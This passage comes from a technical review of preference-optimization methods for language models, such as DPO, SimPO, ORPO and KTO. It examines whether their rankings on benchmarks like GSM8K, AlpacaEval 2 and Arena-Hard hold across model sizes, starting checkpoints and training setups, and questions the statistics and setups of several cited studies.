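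Only the reversal between SFT and DPO appears under both scores, and it matters less to someone choosing between preference methods. It also partly reflects a difference in training data, since SFT trained the models to copy the short solutions that come with GSM8K, while DPO trained them on their own answers. A 1.5B model that solves 31% of the problems may have much more to learn from those solutions than a 7B model that already solves 76%.

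### The 3B models

Before training, the 3B model scored 10.69% with strict matching, about a third of the 1.5B model's score. With flexible extraction it scored 62.93%, so it could evidently solve most of the problems but rarely wrote its answers in the required format.

| 3B model, all weights trained | Strict (%) | Flexible (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.69 | 62.93 |
| SFT | 18.04 | 44.28 |
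| DPO | 16.45 | 42.91 |
| SimPO | 6.90 | 40.56 |

(These are the original runs, so the strict scores for SFT and DPO differ slightly from those in the comparison of four sizes.)

SFT and DPO raised the model's strict scores, but all three methods lowered its flexible scores by 19 to 22 points. Training may have taught the model to give shorter or less careful answers, or the model may have written more numbers after the answer. Either way, comparing methods that all damage the model is a poor guide to which would help a model most.

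Li does not state how many worked examples the 3B prompts included. If there were none, as at 0.5B, the models had no example of the required format to copy. That would explain the low strict score and also mean that the test changed between 3B and 7B.

These numbers are unusual compared with results from other software. *Algorithm Baselines*, a list of reference scores for the open-source reinforcement learning library verl, includes several of the same checkpoints. Its untrained 0.5B model scores 36.4% on GSM8K, higher than any of Li's trained 0.5B models. After training with GRPO and LoRA, the 1.5B model reaches 77.9% and the 3B model reaches 86.1%, slightly above the best 7B model in Li's study. Prompts and scoring may differ, and GRPO is a different kind of training from Li's. Still, the verl scores suggest that Li's poor results at 3B are due more to the setup than to the limits of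 a 3B model.

Li claims that size drives the reversal and attributes to it the 67.9-point rise in DPO with LoRA between 3B and 7B. But the model's strict score before any training rises by 65.1 points over the same step, and most of that must come from formatting, since the 3B model already had a flexible score of 63%.

### LoRA and the missing comparison

Li trained the 7B models differently from the smaller ones. oxRL, the software Li wrote for the study, uses LoRA by default for models of 7B and above. LoRA restricts how the weights can change, which could affect some losses more than others. That effect could be mistaken for an effect of size.

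Li anticipated this objection and trained the 3B model both ways:

| Method | 3B, all weights | 3B, LoRA | 7B, all weights | 7B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 18.35 | 18.04 | not run | 76.42 |
| DPO | 14.44 | 16.00 | not run | 83.85 |
| SimPO | 6.90 | 6.90 | not run | 85.82 |

The values in the two 3B columns are close, and the order is the same in both. Li concludes that LoRA has no detectable effect at 3B and is unlikely to explain the reversal at 7B. Li could not train all the weights of the 7B model on the available hardware, and concedes that the question cannot be fully settled without doing so.

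The argument assumes that LoRA affects a 7B model in the same way as a 3B model. The study's main finding is that a method's effect changes with model size, which casts doubt on this assumption. The 3B model is also a poor test of LoRA's effect, because its strict scores mostly measure formatting.

The 3B columns have another problem. SFT scored 18.04% and SimPO 6.90% both in the original runs, which trained all the weights, and in the LoRA runs. These scores correspond to 238 and 91 correct answers out of 1,319. Training all the weights should produce a different model from training small added matrices, so two exact matches out of three would be a surprising coincidence. Someone would need to check the saved models before relying on these runs to rule out LoRA.

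Li also used the same learning rate with and without LoRA. LoRA usually needs a higher rate, so the 7B models may have trained too little. That could be why SFT raised the 7B model's score by only 0.6 points.

### An unexplained jump in training time

Li's table of training times suggests another difference between the 7B runs and the others:

| Method | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14 min | 12 min | about 330 min |
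| DPO | 20 min | 13 min | about 360 min |
| SimPO | 14 min | 12 min | about 330 min |

From 3B to 7B, the number of parameters rises by a factor of about 2.3, but training time rises by a factor of more than 27. LoRA should reduce the computation needed for each step. Li does not explain the increase in training time.

The stated schedule is three passes of 400 small batches, or 1,200 batches in total, and the listed settings imply one prompt per batch. Training at 3B took 12 minutes, or 0.6 seconds per batch, which is reasonable for this hardware. On the same schedule, the 330 minutes at 7B would be 16.5 seconds per batch, which is very slow. If the 7B runs instead went through all 7,473 training problems three times, they processed 22,419 examples at 0.9 seconds per example, which is much closer to the 3B speed.

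In that case, the 7B models received almost 19 times as much training as the smaller ones, which could have caused the reversal. Nothing in the paper confirms this explanation. One alternative is that the software kept moving weights between the GPU and main memory, which can slow training by a large factor. The training logs should record the number of steps, which would settle the question.

### One run per method

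Because of the seed fault, each 7B score effectively comes from a single run. After fixing the fault, Li retrained some of the 3B models but none of the 7B models.

Single runs at this size could be misleading. The two DPO runs at 3B scored 16.45% and 12.43%, a difference of 4 points from the seed alone. The first may not be a new run, because it has exactly the same score as the run before the fix, whereas at 1.5B no retrained model matched its earlier score.

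How much this matters at 7B depends on how much scores vary between seeds, which nobody has measured. With flexible extraction, DPO leads SFT by 4.7 points. If the standard deviation between seeds is 1 point, that lead is still 2.3 standard errors. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the lead drops to 1.5 standard errors, too little to rule out chance.

The preference data may also have changed with model size, because a 7B model makes fewer mistakes to build pairs from. Li lists the use of a single model family as a limitation. Li defends starting from instruction-tuned checkpoints, arguing that most practitioners do so and that DPO and SimPO still gained 8 and 10 points at 7B.

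Li recommends testing methods at the model size one intends to use, which is sensible regardless of the details of the comparison. Li also recommends preferring SimPO at 7B and above with LoRA, but this advice is much weaker because it relies on single runs, one model family, one task and the stricter of two scores.

### Llama at 3B and 8B

Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data and tuned each method's settings separately at each size. The two models come from different releases, but the comparison avoids the untuned settings and the change to LoRA that complicate Li's results.

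At 3B, the eight methods had similar length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with overlapping intervals. On Arena-Hard, the pairwise methods (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) did slightly better than the pointwise ones, but no method led on every measure. The permutation test gave mixed results. At 8B, all four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones, and the same test gave a p-value of 0.014 on every measure.

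The pattern at 3B may partly be a floor effect, since the highest Arena-Hard score there was 6.8%, compared with 21.5% at 8B, and low win rates leave little room for differences. The Reddit summarization scores, in contrast, were close to the ceiling. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the type of loss matters mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty for the model, which they attribute to how the losses use its limited capacity.

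Here the methods separate as the model grows, which has different consequences from a reversal in their ranking. A method that ranks in the middle at 3B may be clearly better or worse than the others at 8B, so the small experiment doesn't identify the best method, but it doesn't point to the wrong one either. All the pairwise methods are in the better group at 8B, so a reader who chose a pointwise method because the 3B scores looked equal would have ended up with a worse one.

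### Qwen at 7B and 14B

The same researchers repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5 at 7B and 14B with mathematics problems. The models started from base checkpoints, went through SFT, and then trained on fixed preference pairs. Each average covers six benchmarks, two of which appear separately:

| Method | Average, 7B | Average, 14B | GSM8K, 7B | GSM8K, 14B | MATH500, 7B | MATH500, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
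| DPO | 30.17 | 32.78 | 82.95 | 87.33 | 50.11 | 54.72 |
| IPO | 29.96 | 32.27 | 82.36 | 86.57 | 48.66 | 54.16 |
| ORPO | 29.66 | 32.77 | 83.03 | 86.90 | 48.82 | 55.03 |
| SimPO | 28.92 | 31.48 | 78.93 | 85.85 | 48.37 | 54.46 |
| Cal-DPO | 29.36 | 30.97 | 82.72 | 87.61 | 46.94 | 51.21 |
| ASFT | 29.03 | 30.78 | 81.32 | 83.86 | 47.85 | 51.21 |
| NCA | 28.61 | 30.79 | 79.09 | 86.93 | 47.15 | 50.31 |
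| APO-Zero | 28.37 | 30.81 | 80.71 | 87.17 | 45.86 | 50.52 |

(All figures are percentages of correct answers. The first four methods are pairwise and the last four pointwise. MATH500 has 500 competition problems.)

On the six-benchmark average, 22 of the 28 pairs of methods rank in the same order at both sizes and 6 reverse, so tau is $(22-6)/28\approx0.57$. None of the six reversals is convincing, because in each one the gap between the two methods is less than two standard errors for at least one model size, even counting only the variation between the four random seeds. DPO came first at both sizes, so a reader who chose it at 7B would also have had the best method at 14B.

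The researchers describe the two groups as comparable at 7B and clearly separate at 14B, but the averages suggest a more gradual change. The pairwise methods lead by 0.8 points at 7B and by 1.5 points at 14B. At 7B, only three of the 70 possible divisions into groups of four give an advantage at least this large (p = 0.043). The lead almost doubles at 14B, but the increase of 0.65 points is only about 1.4 standard errors, judging by the spread of methods within each group. A clear separation at 14B and a doubtful one at 7B do not by themselves prove that the separation grew.

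Better evidence for growth comes from two additional scores, each of which the researchers put into both a pairwise and a pointwise loss. One is the score from AlphaPO and the other comes from a variant of DPO called f-DPO. Because the score is the same in both versions, only the form of the loss differs:

| Score | Pairwise lead at 7B (points) | Pairwise lead at 14B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaPO | 0.23 | 2.35 |
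| f-DPO (forward KL) | 0.30 | 0.89 |

Both leads grow with size, but the growth for AlphaPO may be overstated. At 14B, its pointwise version did best at the lowest value of $\alpha$ the researchers tried, so a lower value might have narrowed the gap. They also tried fewer values of $\alpha$ at 14B than at 7B.

The ranking also depends on the benchmark. On MATH500, all four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones at both sizes, and their average lead grows from 2.0 to 3.8 points. On GSM8K at 14B, a pointwise method, Cal-DPO, comes first, and seven of the eight methods are within 1.8 points of each other. GSM8K scores are so high at this size that the benchmark may be too easy to separate the methods. Testing only on GSM8K, as Li did when comparing sizes, would have missed the clearest difference between pairwise and pointwise methods.

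SimPO's results also conflict with Li's. On GSM8K with a 7B Qwen2.5 model, SimPO came first of five methods in one study and last of eight in the other. At 14B it was seventh of eight, 1.5 points behind DPO. Reaching 7B is therefore not enough to make SimPO the best method, even within one model family and on one benchmark. The cause of the different rankings can't be isolated, because the studies differ in starting checkpoint, preference data, tuning, use of LoRA and required answer format.

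### Models above 14B

In an older study that included larger models, Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on Pythia models from 1.4B to 12B and first-generation Llama models from 7B to 30B. KTO matched or beat DPO across this range. When the researchers skipped SFT, KTO led on all three Llama models, and its lead was statistically significant at 7B and 30B. On Pythia, they found no significant difference. The two families overlap in size, so size alone can't explain the difference between them. Within each family, DPO showed no sign of overtaking KTO as models grew.

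That series used one common recipe and models that are now several generations old. The largest size at which researchers have compared several methods after tuning each one separately is 14B, in the mathematics experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues. Newer papers often stop at smaller sizes. *TUR-DPO* (2026), which introduces a DPO variant that extracts and scores a graph for each response, limits its controlled comparison to 7B and 8B models because they are small enough for repeated runs with several seeds. The paper predicts that the method will carry over to larger models because its extra steps do not depend on parameter count. It leaves tests at 13B to 70B and above to future work and expects them to need their own hyperparameter tuning. Anyone who uses separately tuned comparisons to choose a method for a 70B model is therefore relying on results from models at most a fifth of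 that size.

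## When the starting checkpoint changes

A reader can match a paper's model family and size and still start preference training from a different checkpoint. The paper's runs may have started from the base model while the reader starts from an SFT model, or both may start from SFT models, one trained on far more data than the other. The paper may also have used the researchers' own SFT model while the reader uses a company's released instruction-tuned model. In most of the evidence on these cases, something else changed along with the checkpoint, such as the loss, the hyperparameters or the preference data.

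### ORPO and ASFT with and without a separate SFT stage

ORPO and ASFT are designed to start from a base model, with an SFT term in the loss replacing a separate SFT stage. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested whether a separate stage still helps, using Llama 3.1 8B. In the runs from the base model, they trained on UltraFeedback's preference pairs for one or two passes. In the other runs, they first ran one pass of SFT on UltraFeedback's chosen responses, then one pass of preference training on the pairs. Both stages used the same dataset, so SFT added no new text.

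These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent:

| Start | Loss | ORPO | ASFT | ORPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | with SFT term | 14.8 | 14.5 | 0.3 |
| SFT model | with SFT term | 13.4 | 11.4 | 2.0 |
| SFT model | preference term only | 24.1 | 16.4 | 7.7 |

ORPO and ASFT score nearly the same when training starts from the base model. When they are trained without the SFT term after a separate SFT stage, ORPO leads ASFT by 7.7 points, or seven standard errors, and is level with DPO, which scored 23.4% from the same SFT checkpoint. A reader who saw only the base-model results might reasonably pick either method for use after SFT.

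The middle row suggests that most of this change came from removing the SFT term rather than from the new starting checkpoint. Moving to the SFT checkpoint with the loss unchanged widened ORPO's lead by 1.7 points, which is only 1.2 standard errors. Removing the SFT term then widened it by another 5.7 points. ASFT's preference term already contains the negative log-probability of the chosen response. With the weight $\lambda$ at 1, which worked best from the base model, the extra SFT term doubles the pressure to imitate that response. A model that has just been through SFT on the same responses probably gains little from more imitation.

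The rows also differ in training settings. The best learning rates for runs starting from the base model were about ten times those for runs starting from the SFT model, and the base runs did best with two passes over the data. The table is therefore good evidence that these methods rank differently under the complete one-stage and two-stage recipes, but much weaker evidence about the effect of the checkpoint alone.

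Meng and colleagues found that ORPO with its SFT term did better from an SFT checkpoint than from a base model, but here it did slightly worse from the SFT checkpoint. The SFT data may explain the difference. Their SFT model was trained on UltraChat, a separate dataset of about 200,000 conversations, so it had knowledge that the preference data lacked.

If a paper runs ORPO from the base model and DPO after SFT, as their inventors intended, it compares two whole training recipes. On these numbers, DPO would win by 8.6 points. When both methods start from the same SFT checkpoint and ORPO's loss has no SFT term, ORPO is 0.7 points ahead of DPO on this benchmark and 2.2 points behind on Arena-Hard. Neither gap is clearly larger than noise.

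### DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO without SFT

Methods that normally follow SFT can also start from a base model. In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B with DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO from three starting points: the base model, a public SFT model trained on UltraChat, and the released Mistral Instruct. They used UltraFeedback's pairs every time, so their comparison of checkpoints is cleaner than most.

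When training started from the base model, DPO and IPO scored lower on MT-Bench than a model trained only with SFT, while KTO and CPO roughly matched the SFT-only model. CPO can learn to answer questions through its SFT term, and KTO, as a pointwise method, directly raises the probability of each good response.

The results on other benchmarks look quite different. The reasoning column is the plain mean of seven tests, most of them multiple-choice, and all figures are percentages:

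| Method | GSM8K, base start | GSM8K, SFT start | GSM8K, Instruct start | Reasoning, base start | Reasoning, SFT start | Reasoning, Instruct start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 42.2 | 34.7 | 38.3 | 71.1 | 68.8 | 70.6 |
| DPO | 36.0 | 30.6 | 33.6 | 70.6 | 68.3 | 70.3 |
| CPO | 34.2 | 27.9 | 38.5 | 69.1 | 67.0 | 68.0 |
| IPO | 19.9 | 31.3 | 38.1 | 70.7 | 67.2 | 70.3 |

DPO from the base model did badly on MT-Bench, but on GSM8K it scored 5 points higher than DPO after SFT and 9 points higher than the SFT model (26.8%). The GSM8K prompts included five worked examples, so a model could follow their pattern without having learned to chat. SFT on general conversations may also have weakened the model's arithmetic. The published tables omit the base model without further training, so they don't show whether DPO improved its mathematics or only preserved its existing ability.

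IPO's rank on GSM8K depends heavily on the starting checkpoint. It ranked second of the four methods when training started from the SFT checkpoint, 3.4 points ahead of CPO, but last when training started from the base model, 14.3 points behind CPO. The 14.3-point gap is more than eight standard errors. The 3.4-point gap is 1.9 standard errors by the simple formula, just short of significance, and about 2.7 by Wang's rule of thumb for models that answer the same questions. IPO's margin over CPO changed by 17.8 points between the two starts, which is too much for noise in the test questions to explain, although each score comes from one training run.

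KTO's lead over DPO is much steadier. On GSM8K, it is 6.1 points when training starts from the base model, 4.1 after SFT and 4.7 from Mistral Instruct, each more than two standard errors. This fits the earlier finding by Ethayarajh and colleagues that KTO beat DPO on three Llama models without SFT.

On the reasoning tests, the starting checkpoint barely affects the ranking. KTO is first and CPO last in all three columns, and only DPO and IPO, whose scores are close, change places. An error in one of the paper's averages could make the checkpoint seem to matter more. Saeidi and colleagues give DPO's average after SFT as 65.64, which would put it last, below even the SFT model. The seven scores in the same row average 68.3, which puts DPO second. The figure 65.64 is also DPO's average in another of their tables, so it was probably copied by accident.

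All the runs used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ and a beta of 0.1. That beta is 20 times the best value that Gorbatovski and colleagues found for DPO on Mistral 7B and 100 times the best for IPO, so IPO might not collapse from the base model with a lower beta. Until someone repeats the experiment with tuning, the finding applies only to IPO with a beta of 0.1.

### The evidence from COALA

Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, also studied SFT and non-SFT starting checkpoints, across six models with 82 million to 8 billion parameters. Their method, COALA, does not change the language model's weights. It trains a small network on the model's internal features to predict which response people would prefer, then uses that network to steer which tokens the model generates.

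One study compared COALA with DPO, ORPO and plain SFT, and concluded that DPO needs prior SFT to be effective and that ORPO was the most robust without it. This agrees with the Mistral results, in which DPO did poorly on MT-Bench without prior SFT but CPO, which has an SFT term like ORPO, did not.

A method that is robust to the starting checkpoint can still score lower than others. In the AlpacaEval 2 results for models that started from SFT, DPO beat ORPO in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. Its lead in length-controlled win rate ranged from 1.6 points on Mistral 7B to 16.8 on Llama 3.1 8B. ORPO could overtake DPO without SFT if DPO loses a lot and ORPO loses little, but we can't tell from the benchmark scores Feng and Pilanci present, which all come from models that started from SFT. They also print sample answers from Llama 3.1 8B without SFT, but these cover only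 two prompts, far too few to rank methods.

The study's scores are also hard to compare with those from other studies because it replaced the usual scoring with a win rate that excludes ties, used GPT-4o as the judge, and averaged over 20 questions per judge. It is mainly useful as a second observation, by a different group, that DPO depends more on SFT than methods with an SFT term do.

### A little SFT or a lot

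Most readers will do some SFT but may have much less data than the researchers whose ranking they want to use. To test whether the amount of SFT data matters, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained seven SFT checkpoints of Llama 3.1 8B on 1%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of UltraChat (2,079 to 207,865 conversations). They then applied their eight methods to each checkpoint and to the base model, and measured the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

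Every method gained from SFT, and most of the gain came from a small share of the data. With about 10% of the data, or some 21,000 conversations, the methods reached at least 95% of their full-dataset scores. With more than 5% of the data, the pairwise methods generally did better than the pointwise ones, as they did with the full dataset.

With only 1% to 5% of the data, the order was different, with DPO and IPO in the lead. At 3%, or about 6,200 conversations, ASFT came third, ahead of ORPO and SimPO, which both beat it after full SFT. A team that has written a few thousand examples for a specialized task could be in this range, so a ranking from a fully trained SFT model might not apply to it.

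But the researchers chose each method's hyperparameters on the checkpoint with full SFT and reused them on all the others. The learning rates differed by a factor of more than three:

| Method | Learning rate | Place with 3% of the SFT data |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, IPO | $10\times10^{-7}$ | first and second |
| ASFT | $7\times10^{-7}$ | third |
| SimPO | $6\times10^{-7}$ | below ASFT |
| ORPO | $5\times10^{-7}$ | below ASFT |
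| APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO | $3\times10^{-7}$ | below ASFT |

The methods with the three highest learning rates took the top three places. This could be a coincidence, since the pattern was identified only after the fact, but it might be expected because a model with little SFT has to change more before it answers well. The researchers trained with Adam, so how far each update moves the weights depends largely on the learning rate rather than the size of the gradients. A rate that is ideal for refining a well-trained model may therefore be too low for a model with little SFT.

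Gorbatovski and colleagues point out instead that DPO and IPO both use a reference policy. The reference policy can't be the whole explanation, because APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO use one too, and at 3% all three lost to ASFT, which has none.

Retuning would test the learning-rate explanation. Trying four learning rates for each of the eight methods on the 3% checkpoint, with beta fixed at its best value, would take 32 runs. If DPO and IPO still led, there would be much stronger evidence that their advantage comes from the loss. The original experiment can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the learning rate, and it appears to have had one run per method and checkpoint. With standard errors of about 0.8 points on each score, two methods would have to differ by about 2.2 points to rule out noise in the test questions.

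This problem seems less likely to undermine the finding that 10% of UltraChat is nearly enough, because better settings would probably raise the scores of the models with little SFT. The methods might therefore need even less data than the experiment suggests.

### From an SFT model to a released one

Released instruction-tuned models are popular starting points because they are already good. Meng and colleagues compare methods starting from SFT models in their Base setup and from released instruction-tuned models in their Instruct setup. The preference pairs also change between the setups, from other models' responses to the released model's own, so any change in the ranking could come from either the starting checkpoint or the preference pairs.

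The ranking by length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 is fairly similar for Base and Instruct, with a Kendall's tau of 0.69 for Mistral and 0.67 for Llama. This agreement is at least as high as that between the two families, and it is again due in large part to the stable top three.

On Arena-Hard, the two families give different answers:

| Method | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama Base | Llama Instruct |
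|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 16.6 (1) | 21.0 (2) | 23.4 (1) | 33.8 (1) |
| DPO | 10.4 (2) | 16.3 (7) | 15.9 (4) | 32.6 (3) |
| R-DPO | 8.0 (3) | 16.1 (9) | 17.2 (3) | 33.1 (2) |
| IPO | 7.5 (4) | 16.2 (8) | 17.8 (2) | 30.5 (4) |
| SLiC-HF | 7.3 (5) | 18.9 (4) | 6.0 (8) | 26.2 (8) |
| ORPO | 7.0 (6) | 20.8 (3) | 10.8 (6) | 25.8 (9) |
| CPO | 6.9 (7) | 22.6 (1) | 5.8 (9) | 28.8 (5) |
| RRHF | 5.8 (8) | 18.1 (5) | 6.3 (7) | 26.5 (6) |
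| KTO | 5.6 (9) | 17.9 (6) | 12.5 (5) | 26.4 (7) |

(Win rates in percent, with ranks in brackets.)

For Mistral, 16 of the 36 pairs of methods keep their order and 20 reverse, so tau is $(16-20)/36\approx-0.11$. For Llama, 27 keep their order and 9 reverse, so tau is $(27-9)/36=0.5$. It might seem that the checkpoint matters for Mistral and not for Llama. Comparing every setup with every other one suggests a narrower conclusion:

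| | Mistral Base | Llama Base | Llama Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Base | 0.44 | | |
| Llama Instruct | 0.61 | 0.50 | |
| Mistral Instruct | −0.11 | −0.44 | −0.28 |

The rankings from the first three setups agree moderately with one another, even when both the model family and the checkpoint change. The Mistral Instruct ranking disagrees with all three. The table therefore shows one unusual setup, not that switching to a released model generally changes the ranking. There is no obvious way to know in advance whether a new model will resemble Mistral Instruct.

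In that setup, the five methods without a reference policy took the first five places, and the four with one took the last four. A random ranking would produce this split one time in 126, though nobody had predicted it. The split doesn't hold for released models in general, because R-DPO, DPO and IPO came second to fourth on Llama Instruct.

### DPO against CPO on Mistral

Only one of the 20 reversals on Mistral counts as a reordering, which requires both gaps to be larger than noise by the simple formula. DPO beat CPO by 3.5 points in the Base setup and lost to it by 6.3 in the Instruct setup. The first gap barely qualifies, at 1.97 standard errors, and the second is 2.5 standard errors. One such result among 36 pairs could be luck, but the two gaps differ by 9.8 points, or 3.2 standard errors.

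CPO's long responses probably explain much of it, because the reversal also appears in the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and disappears after the adjustment for length:

| Measure | DPO's lead over CPO, Mistral Base | DPO's lead over CPO, Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | +3.5 | −6.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | +3.6 | −3.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | +5.3 | +3.0 |

A reader who cares about concise answers could therefore prefer DPO on both Mistral checkpoints.

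On Arena-Hard, SimPO scores highest when training starts from Mistral Base, and CPO scores highest from Mistral Instruct. Choosing SimPO for Mistral Instruct would lose 1.6 points, while choosing CPO for Mistral Base would lose 9.7. On Llama, SimPO scores highest from both checkpoints, so choosing a method from the other checkpoint's results would lose nothing.

The choice of method also matters less on this benchmark when training starts from the released models. The best and worst methods are 17.6 points apart on Llama Base and 8.0 on Llama Instruct. But this isn't a general rule, because the same gap in length-controlled win rate grows from 11.2 to 17.8 points.

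Hyperparameters also don't necessarily carry over from an SFT model to a released one. Meng and colleagues found that a smaller beta could raise the win rate on Mistral Base, even though it let the model drift further from the reference policy. They suspect that staying close to a weak reference model has little benefit. On Llama Instruct, a beta as large as 10 sometimes worked better.

### A released model with the same preference pairs

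Separating the effect of the checkpoint from that of the preference data would require training both the SFT model and the released model on both sets of pairs. Meng and colleagues ran only two of these four combinations for each family. Saeidi and colleagues ran something close to a third when they trained Mistral Instruct on UltraFeedback, the same pairs they used after SFT, but the underlying Mistral release also changed from version 0.1 to 0.2.

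CPO again gained on DPO, this time in mathematics. On GSM8K, it trailed DPO by 2.7 points when training started from the SFT model but led by 4.9 points when training started from Mistral Instruct. The first gap is 1.5 standard errors by the simple formula, so the ranking did not clearly reverse, but the two gaps differ by 7.7 points, or 3.0 standard errors. This difference can't come from the preference pairs, which were the same, or from a judge's preference for long responses, because a program checks the answers. Mistral Instruct itself may suit CPO better in some respects, at least with these untuned settings.

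CPO's advantage did not extend to other tests. CPO was still last on the reasoning average, and on MT-Bench it scored 7.08, below the 7.47 that Mistral Instruct reached with further SFT alone. The other three methods scored between 7.51 and 7.60. Saeidi and colleagues write that KTO did best on MT-Bench from this checkpoint, but IPO has the highest score in their table. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so a lead of 0.09 is too small to show which method is better.

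MT-Bench also allows a rough check on whether the source of the preference pairs changes the ranking, since both groups started from the same version of Mistral Instruct and used GPT-4 as the judge. With pairs the model had written itself, IPO scored 7.8, KTO 7.7, DPO 7.6 and CPO 7.5. With UltraFeedback's pairs, IPO was again first and CPO last, with KTO and DPO tied. These orders are compatible, so there is no sign of a change. But MT-Bench separates methods so poorly that a change would probably not show up in its scores, and neither group tested the other's preference data on Arena-Hard, where the ranking on Mistral Instruct was very unusual.

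## Why methods change places

Untuned settings or scoring rules can account for some of the reported reorderings, and Li attributes the one between small and large Qwen models to answer format. Four other explanations could apply more widely: the probabilities the starting checkpoint already gives to the responses, the model's limited capacity, the distance between the preference data and the model, and how much room the benchmark leaves for scores to differ. A cause can explain a reordering only if it affects two methods differently and its strength varies between models.

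### The checkpoint's own probabilities

At the first step of DPO training, the model and the reference policy are identical, so the log-ratio $h$ between them is zero for every response. DPO's gradient gives each pair a weight of $\sigma(-\beta[h(y_w)-h(y_l)])$, which starts at $\sigma(0)=0.5$ for every pair on every model. SimPO has no reference policy, and its weight is $\sigma(\gamma-\beta[g(y_w)-g(y_l)])$, where $g$ is the average log-probability per token. This weight starts at a value that depends on the checkpoint.

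Take a beta of 2 and a margin of 1. Suppose one checkpoint gives the chosen response an average log-probability of −0.9 and the rejected one −1.1. The gap is 0.2, and SimPO's weight is $\sigma(1-0.4)\approx0.65$. A different checkpoint might give the same two responses −1.3 and −0.7. The gap is then −0.6, and the weight is $\sigma(1+1.2)\approx0.90$. ORPO's weight depends on the checkpoint too:

| Average log-probability, chosen and rejected | DPO | SimPO | ORPO (beta 1) |
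|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 and −1.1 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| −1.3 and −0.7 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

SimPO gives this pair about 40% more weight when the checkpoint misorders it than when it orders it correctly, while DPO gives it the same weight in both cases. The practical effect is smaller than 40%, because optimizers such as Adam cancel most of any change that affects all pairs alike, leaving mainly the differences in weight between pairs on the same checkpoint. If half of the pairs look like the first row and half like the second, the misordered half gets 58% of the total weight under SimPO and 50% under DPO.

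DPO weights preference pairs differently once training changes their log-ratios, but a low beta keeps the weights close together. A log-ratio gap of 50 nats lowers a pair's weight from 0.50 to only 0.46 with a beta of 0.003, which worked best on Llama 3.1 8B, but to 0.007 with a beta of 0.1, which worked best on Qwen2.5 7B.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* examines what DPO does with misordered pairs, in which the reference policy gives the rejected response the higher probability. Let $c=\log[\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)]$ be the size of the error. The trained model orders the pair correctly only if $h(y_w)-h(y_l)$ reaches $c$, which means that the loss on that pair has to fall to $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. With a beta of 0.1, the thresholds are:

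| Error $c$ (nats) | Loss needed for the correct order |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.007 |

The loss starts at 0.69. An error of 20 nats between two 200-token responses is a difference of only 0.1 nats per token, which is not extreme.

The researchers trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data, using three seeds each. On Pythia, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the misordered pairs when validation loss was lowest. The loss had fallen mainly because the gaps widened on pairs that the model already ordered correctly. The researchers also tested released models. Zephyr 7B, trained with DPO, gave the chosen response the higher total probability in 42% of the pairs from one dataset. Chosen responses tend to be longer, which explains part of the shortfall, but the figure was still only 54% when the researchers compared averages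 per token.

A model trained with DPO keeps most of its checkpoint's ranking of preferred and rejected responses, including the mistakes. SimPO's loss directly compares the average log-probabilities of the two responses, so training initially pushes hardest on the pairs the checkpoint ranks wrongly. The two methods may therefore respond differently to a new checkpoint.

But correcting more pairs doesn't always produce a better model. In another experiment, the researchers multiplied the reference policy's term in DPO's loss by nine factors from 0 to 2 and trained a Pythia 2.8B model with each. While the model stayed close to its starting weights, the share of correctly ordered pairs and the win rate rose together. When it moved further away, the share of correctly ordered pairs kept rising but the win rate fell. A loss that gives the reference policy less influence can order the training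 pairs better and still produce worse answers.

The tuned comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues also gives little evidence that this cause has a strong effect. If it did, the gap between SimPO and ORPO on one side and DPO and IPO on the other should change with the model. In length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, the average of SimPO and ORPO was 0.7 points below that of DPO and IPO on Llama 3.2 3B and about half a point above it on Llama 3.1 8B. Neither difference is larger than noise. In the same comparison, having a reference policy made results more stable across settings but did not change the best score a method could reach.

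Researchers can use this explanation to predict, without training an untried model, whether SimPO's performance relative to DPO is likely to change. They can run the preference pairs through both checkpoints and compare the distributions of SimPO's starting weights. If the distributions are similar, the relative performance should not change for this reason. If the new checkpoint misorders many more pairs, or different ones, the gap between the methods is more likely to change, but the theory doesn't predict in which direction.

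### Capacity and prompt-specific bias

Gorbatovski and colleagues offer a different account, which concerns the difference between pairwise and pointwise losses. They define a prompt's bias as the average score a model gives to all the responses to that prompt, where the score is DPO's log-ratio or ORPO's log-odds. Some prompts have high scores for both responses and others have low scores for both, but this doesn't help to rank the two responses.

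To find out whether a loss rewards changes in the bias, add the same small amount $\varepsilon$ to every score for a prompt. The loss changes by $\varepsilon G$, where $G$ is the sum of its slopes with respect to the individual scores:

$$G=\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y_w)}+\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y_l)}.$$

For a pairwise loss, the two slopes are equal and opposite, so $G$ is always zero and the loss does not directly push both scores up or down together.

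For a pointwise loss, the two slopes don't have to cancel. ASFT with a beta of 1 gives $G=P(y_w)+P(y_l)-1$, where $P$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For the pair with average log-probabilities of −0.9 and −1.1, that is $0.41+0.33-1=-0.26$. Because $G$ is negative, raising both scores equally lowers the loss, even though their order doesn't change.

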